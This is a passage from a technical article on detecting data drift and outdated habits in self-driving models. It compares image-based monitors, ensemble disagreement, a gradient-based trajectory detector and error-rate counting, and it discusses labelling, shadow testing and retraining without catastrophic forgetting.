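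The software then splits the eight images into two groups of four in every possible way. The group averages differ by 4 or more in 2 of the 70 splits, so a gap this large would occur about 3% of the time if nothing had changed. A developer who tolerates a 5% false-alarm rate would conclude that the images have changed.

Real systems use hundreds of features, and comparing the average of each one isn't enough. Hinder and colleagues point out that drift can affect only the correlations between features, which people can hardly notice without software. For example, a city might move its cycle lanes from wide streets to narrow ones. The average amount of paint and street width would stay the same, but the combination of cycle lanes and narrow streets would be new to the model. A test can detect this by measuring the distance between images using all their features at once.

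Hinder and colleagues also show that data has drifted exactly when it depends statistically on the time of recording. A developer can therefore train a second network to classify images as coming from the old recordings or from last month. If it does better than chance on images not used in training, the data has drifted. Reviewers can look at the images it classifies most confidently to find out what changed.

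In a large fleet, such tests will nearly always find some difference. If cycle lanes appear in 10.0% of a million old images and 10.2% of a million new ones, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it may not affect the driving. Seasonal changes also cause alarms. A developer can avoid these by comparing January with earlier Januaries, but this takes at least a year of recordings.

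### Judging one image at a time

A two-sample test needs a batch of images, while a monitor in a moving car has to judge each image as it arrives. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, tested monitors that work as follows:

1. A vision foundation model, a large network already trained on a broad range of pictures, turns every image in the driving system's training data into a list of numbers.
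2. A statistical model learns which combinations of these numbers are common in the training data.
3. The monitor converts each new image in the same way and raises an alarm if its combination is rare.

Keser and colleagues tried four foundation models and five statistical methods. The best combination overall was the foundation model Grounding DINO with a normalising flow, a network that reshapes the training data into a bell-shaped distribution so that software can calculate how common any new image is.

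The training images came from Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes from mostly German cities. The researchers set the alarm threshold so that 95% of ordinary Cityscapes images passed, then measured how many changed images also passed, which means that the monitor missed them:

| Changed images | Missed by the best of seven older methods | Missed by Grounding DINO with a flow |
|---|---|---|
| Real hazards on the road | 43% | 16% |
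| Artificial objects added to the scene | 86% | 2% |
| Dense artificial fog | 6% | 0% |
| Artificial rain | 0% | 2% |

Part of the improvement may come from network design, because the older methods all used a different design. When the new approach used a foundation model with the same basic design as the older methods, it missed at least 47% of the foggy images, while the best older method missed 6%. Real weather was also harder to detect than artificial weather. Grounding DINO detected almost all the artificial rain, which included drops on the lens, but missed about a third of the images of real rain.

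The threshold also causes a false alarm on 5% of ordinary images, so a camera that takes ten images a second would trigger one every two seconds on average. Suppose 1 image in 1,000 shows a real hazard and the monitor catches 84% of them. It would also flag about 50 of the other 999 images, so only about 1 alarm in 60 would be true. Hodge and colleagues advise developers to specify the false-alarm rate they will accept at a given detection rate, instead of asking for a "robust" detector.

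*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024), a survey of safety monitors, stresses that some unfamiliar inputs are harmless and some familiar ones are dangerous. It recommends judging a monitor by how well it detects wrong predictions.

Keser and colleagues also did a test closer to this recommendation. They took networks trained on Cityscapes to label each part of an image, such as road or car, and ran them on street scenes from India. The monitor distinguished the Indian scenes from Cityscapes almost perfectly. When the researchers kept only the quarter of Indian images that most resembled Cityscapes, one network's score for matching the correct regions rose from 43.6% to 49.4%. Discarding three-quarters of the images raised the score by less than six points, so unfamiliarity was only loosely related to error.

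### Disagreement among several models

A developer can also train several driving models and check whether they agree, instead of studying the images. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020) uses an ensemble, a group of networks trained on different random samples of the same recordings. The networks tend to agree on scenes that are common in the recordings, but each may generalise differently to an unfamiliar scene.

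Each network scores a planned path by how likely an expert driver would be to take it. The ensemble's uncertainty about the path is the variance of these scores:

uncertainty = variance of log q(path | scene) across the networks

Here q is one network's estimate of that likelihood. If three networks give log scores of −0.9, −1.0 and −1.1 on a familiar street, the variance is about 0.007. If they give −1, −4 and −7 at an unfamiliar roundabout, the variance is 6, which is a reason for the car to drive cautiously.

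The ensemble can also help choose a path. Filos and colleagues tested a planner that picks the path with the best average score, and a more cautious one that picks the path whose lowest score is highest. Suppose three networks give path A scores of −1, −1 and −6, and all give path B −3. The first planner would choose path A because its average is better, and the cautious planner would choose path B because its lowest score is −3 rather than −6.

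They trained the models in one town in the CARLA driving simulator and tested them on kinds of road that the town didn't have. The table shows the share of trips completed without a crash or traffic violation:

| Type of road | Single model | Ensemble, best average | Ensemble, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual turns | 74% | 84% | 87% |
| Hills | 70% | 98% | 88% |
| Roundabouts | 20% | 38% | 42% |

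The ensembles did better on all three, although the results for unusual turns are too uncertain to establish a difference. Even the cautious ensemble failed at most roundabouts. Filos and colleagues also collected 50 crashes for each method and checked the uncertainty four seconds before each one. The ensemble's variance was a useful warning, but the single model's likelihood score couldn't predict the crashes.

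The method did much worse at detecting unfamiliar conditions in real traffic. In *Shifts*, Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021) released 600,000 ten-second scenes recorded by the self-driving fleet of Yandex, a Russian technology company. A model uses the first five seconds of each scene to predict how vehicles will move in the next five. The researchers trained models on scenes from dry days in Moscow and tested them on scenes from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, Michigan, including some in rain and snow.

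Malinin and colleagues measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen scene from the new conditions gets a higher uncertainty score than one from the familiar conditions. Versions of Filos and colleagues' method scored between 50.9% and 52.8%, where guessing gives 50%, and using five models instead of one didn't help. The predictions were nevertheless worse in the new conditions, where one ensemble's average position error was about 30% larger. They suggest that traffic may be so hard to predict everywhere that the uncertainty is high even in familiar conditions.

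### Checking a forecast of the recent past

De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, published a more successful detector for the same scenes in April 2026. They start with an existing network that predicts the movement of nearby vehicles, and leave it unchanged. The detector then works in four steps:

1. It splits the last five seconds of a vehicle's movement into two halves.
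2. A small added network uses the first half to forecast the second.
3. Software compares the forecast with what the vehicle really did and calculates an error.
4. The detector calculates the gradient, which measures how strongly this error would respond to small changes in the numbers entering the added network's last layer. A large gradient suggests an unfamiliar scene.

The second half has already happened, so the software can check its forecast against it without a person supplying the right answer. De Vita and colleagues report an AUROC of 71.0% on the Yandex scenes, compared with 56.8% for the best earlier method. Using the size of the forecasting error alone gave only 51.0%, so nearly all the useful information was in the gradient.

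For a second test, they removed certain manoeuvres from the training data of Argoverse, a collection of recorded vehicle movements, and checked whether the detector recognised them as unfamiliar:

| Removed from training | Best other method | De Vita and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Right turns | 61.0% | 71.3% |
| Left turns | 55.2% | 70.3% |
| Vehicles faster than the median | 70.8% | 79.2% |

On Argoverse, though, unfamiliar movements often had smaller gradients than familiar ones, the reverse of the pattern in the Yandex scenes. De Vita and colleagues suspect that removing so much data prevented the network from training properly. In such a case, an alarm set for large gradients would miss many unfamiliar movements, and the operator might not know that the pattern had reversed.

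They also used the detector to predict crashes in a simple driving simulator. One second before impact, its AUROC was 96.1% at intersections, where the best other method scored 67.9%. At roundabouts, it scored 95.8% against 91.1%. The calculation took three to four milliseconds, so a car could run it continuously. However, one second is a short warning, since a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres in that time. Half of the simulated trips ended in a crash. Crashes are rare on real roads, so a much larger share of the alarms there would be false.

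### The difference between a new place and a later date

The tests by Filos, Keser, Malinin, De Vita and their colleagues use new places, bad weather, added objects or missing manoeuvres. None follows the same streets over several years. A monitor that can distinguish Moscow from Tel Aviv might still fail to detect a new turning ban in Moscow, because the difference between the cities is much larger than the effect of the ban and appears in almost every image.

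Malinin and colleagues did use later dates in a separate test of weather forecasting, training on data up to April 2019 and testing on data from the following months. But the test data also came from colder climates, so the results can't show how much of the change came from time alone.

A direct test would need recordings of the same routes before and after known changes, along with the correct response under each rule. Researchers could then check whether alarms increased on the changed streets but not on nearby unchanged ones. Both sets of recordings would need to come from the same season, so that alarms caused by snow weren't mistaken for detection of the changes.

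### Counting errors over time

A developer who knows when the car made a mistake can test for a rising error rate. Suppose supervising drivers normally correct a car on 2% of its passes through a junction. In n passes, the expected number of corrections is 0.02n, and the standard deviation, the typical amount by which chance moves the count, is √(n × 0.02 × 0.98). The developer sets an alarm at the smallest whole number that is at least three standard deviations above the expected count.

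For 400 passes, the expected count is 8 and the standard deviation is 2.8, so the alarm goes off at 17 corrections. The next table shows how the number of passes affects false alarms and delay, if a car passes the junction 20 times a day and an outdated habit raises the correction rate to 10%:

| Passes counted | Time needed | Alarm at | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of detecting the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
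| 50 | 2.5 days | 4 corrections | 1.8% | 75% |
| 200 | 10 days | 10 corrections | 0.7% | over 99% |
| 400 | 20 days | 17 corrections | 0.3% | nearly 100% |

A fleet that monitored 10,000 unchanged junctions would get about 180 false alarms in each round of the shortest test and about 34 in each round of the longest. The developer could use the short test to decide which junctions to examine further, then wait for more passes before changing anything. Small changes are harder to detect. If the correction rate rose only from 2% to 4%, even the 400-pass test would miss the rise more than half the time.

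Low sun can also lead to more corrections, so the developer should compare the junction with similar ones nearby. If corrections rise every evening at all the junctions that face the setting sun, glare is a more likely cause than a new traffic rule at one of them.

### Which changes each method can detect

The three approaches detect different changes:

| Change | Comparing images | Disagreement among models | Counting errors |
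|---|---|---|---|
| New type of lane marking | Likely | Likely, if the models respond differently | Only if the car makes mistakes |
| New rule with a familiar sign | Possible with many images | Unlikely | Only if the car misses the sign |
| New rule with no visible sign | No | Unlikely | Yes, if somebody marks the old behaviour as wrong |
| Snow, with the same rules | Likely, but the rules aren't outdated | Possible | Only if the car makes mistakes |

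Ensembles are poorly suited to detecting outdated habits because their members learn from the same recordings. Suppose a thousand recordings from Atlanta, made before the "No Turn on Red" signs went up, show drivers turning on red at a junction. Every member would learn to turn there. Once the signs were up, the variance between members would still be low, and the ensemble would make the same illegal turn as a single model. Disagreement between members is a sign of too little training data, so it can miss a habit learned from a large amount of outdated data.

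A developer could instead train one model on recordings from before a certain date and another on later ones. If the two models behaved differently at a junction, the cause might be a changed rule. But the second model would need enough recordings of drivers following the new rule, and the two might also behave differently because one set of recordings included more rain or heavier traffic.

De Vita and colleagues' detector could, in principle, pick up a change in how other drivers behave in a scene that looks the same. After a turning ban, for instance, a vehicle that the network predicts will turn might wait instead. The researchers didn't test this. The detector uses only a few seconds of movement, which could be too short to distinguish a driver who is obeying a ban from one who is waiting for a pedestrian. It would also give no warning while most drivers kept following the old rule.

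### Substitutes for correct answers on the road

To count errors, somebody or something has to decide what the car should have done. In a supervised car, the driver's takeovers can serve as labels. The developer can compare the path the model planned with the one the driver took, and look for junctions where several drivers made the same correction. One takeover is weak evidence, because the driver may have wanted to stop at a shop. And drivers who don't know about a new rule won't correct a car that breaks it.

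A driverless car can send its images to remote staff when its model has low confidence in what to do, and the developer can record their answers as useful labels for these difficult cases. But the car won't send cases where the model follows an outdated rule with high confidence. To find those, staff would also have to review a random sample of high-confidence decisions. If outdated behaviour affected 1 in 1,000 of these decisions, staff would need to check about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Sampling more heavily in places where authorities have recently changed the rules would take less work.

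Traffic violations are a more direct sign of a mistake. Police in California can now issue notices for specific events, which the developer can replay, but these notices are likely to be rare. Developers could get many more labels by running a rule checker over recorded drives after the law changes. The checker could find every turn that the new law made illegal, even if nobody noticed at the time, provided its own rules were current.

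Companies already use software to find examples for retraining. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes a "data flywheel", in which a developer flags wrong predictions from cars in service, corrects their labels, retrains the model and sends it back to the fleet. According to the paper, Waymo uses a "critic" model to flag poor driving automatically in records from more than 100 million autonomous miles, then uses these cases for further training in a simulator.

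An automatic critic can review far more driving than people could watch. But if it learned to judge driving before a rule changed, it could approve the driving model's outdated behaviour. Somebody would have to update the critic too, or give it access to the current law.

Another option is to run a new model beside the old one. Both receive the same sensor data, but only the old model controls the car, and software records where their plans differ. If the two models disagree on 1% of junction passes across a city but on 30 of 50 passes at one junction, staff could review that junction first. The comparison doesn't show which model is right, and it will miss an outdated rule that both models learned.

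A silent test also can't fully show how the new model would drive. If the old model turns at a red light and the new one would have waited, the sensors record only what happens after the turn. The developer needs a simulator or a supervised drive to find out whether the new model would have moved off safely after waiting.

### Retraining without losing old skills

Retraining a model to correct an outdated habit can damage its other behaviour, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Each weight affects many responses, so training on new examples can make the model worse in situations those examples don't include. If the examples all show cars waiting at red lights in Atlanta, the model may also stop turning on red in cities where it is legal.

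Filos and colleagues built a version of their system that learns during a drive. When the ensemble's variance exceeds a threshold, the system requests the right path from an expert and uses it to update its networks. In the tests, CARLA's automatic driver served as the expert. The success rate on the hardest roads rose as the system received more demonstrations. But the researchers warn that the method needs many examples and is prone to catastrophic forgetting, and they didn't try to solve either problem.

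Developers usually mix old recordings with the new ones so that the model retains its earlier skills. But the old recordings may contain the outdated behaviour, and deleting them all could erase useful skills, such as giving way to pedestrians at the same junction. Relabelling only the old response to the changed rule would preserve those skills.

Old tests can cause a similar problem. Before releasing a retrained model, a developer normally tests that it still handles situations the previous version got right. If one of those tests expects the car to turn on red in Atlanta, the corrected model will fail it and the outdated one will pass. The developer therefore has to update the expected answers as well as the training data.

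Even a small loss of skill can outweigh the benefit of a correction. Suppose retraining prevents 50 illegal turns a day at a few changed junctions but adds one error per 1,000 passes through other junctions. A fleet that makes 100,000 of those other passes a day would make 100 new errors. Whether the update is an improvement depends on how dangerous each kind of error is.

Some changes are temporary. Hinder and colleagues use the term "reoccurring drift" for the return of an earlier pattern, as happened on Crediton Road after the roadworks. A model retrained for the diversion would be out of date again once the road reopened, so a temporary rule outside the model works better.

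Retraining can also make a monitor less useful. Keser and colleagues' monitor treats an image as familiar if it resembles the driving system's training data. Once the developer adds images of a changed street to that data and refits the monitor, it will stop raising alarms there, even if the model still learns the old response from the recordings. The lack of alarms doesn't prove that the model has learned the new rule, so the developer should check the car's behaviour on the changed street after the update.
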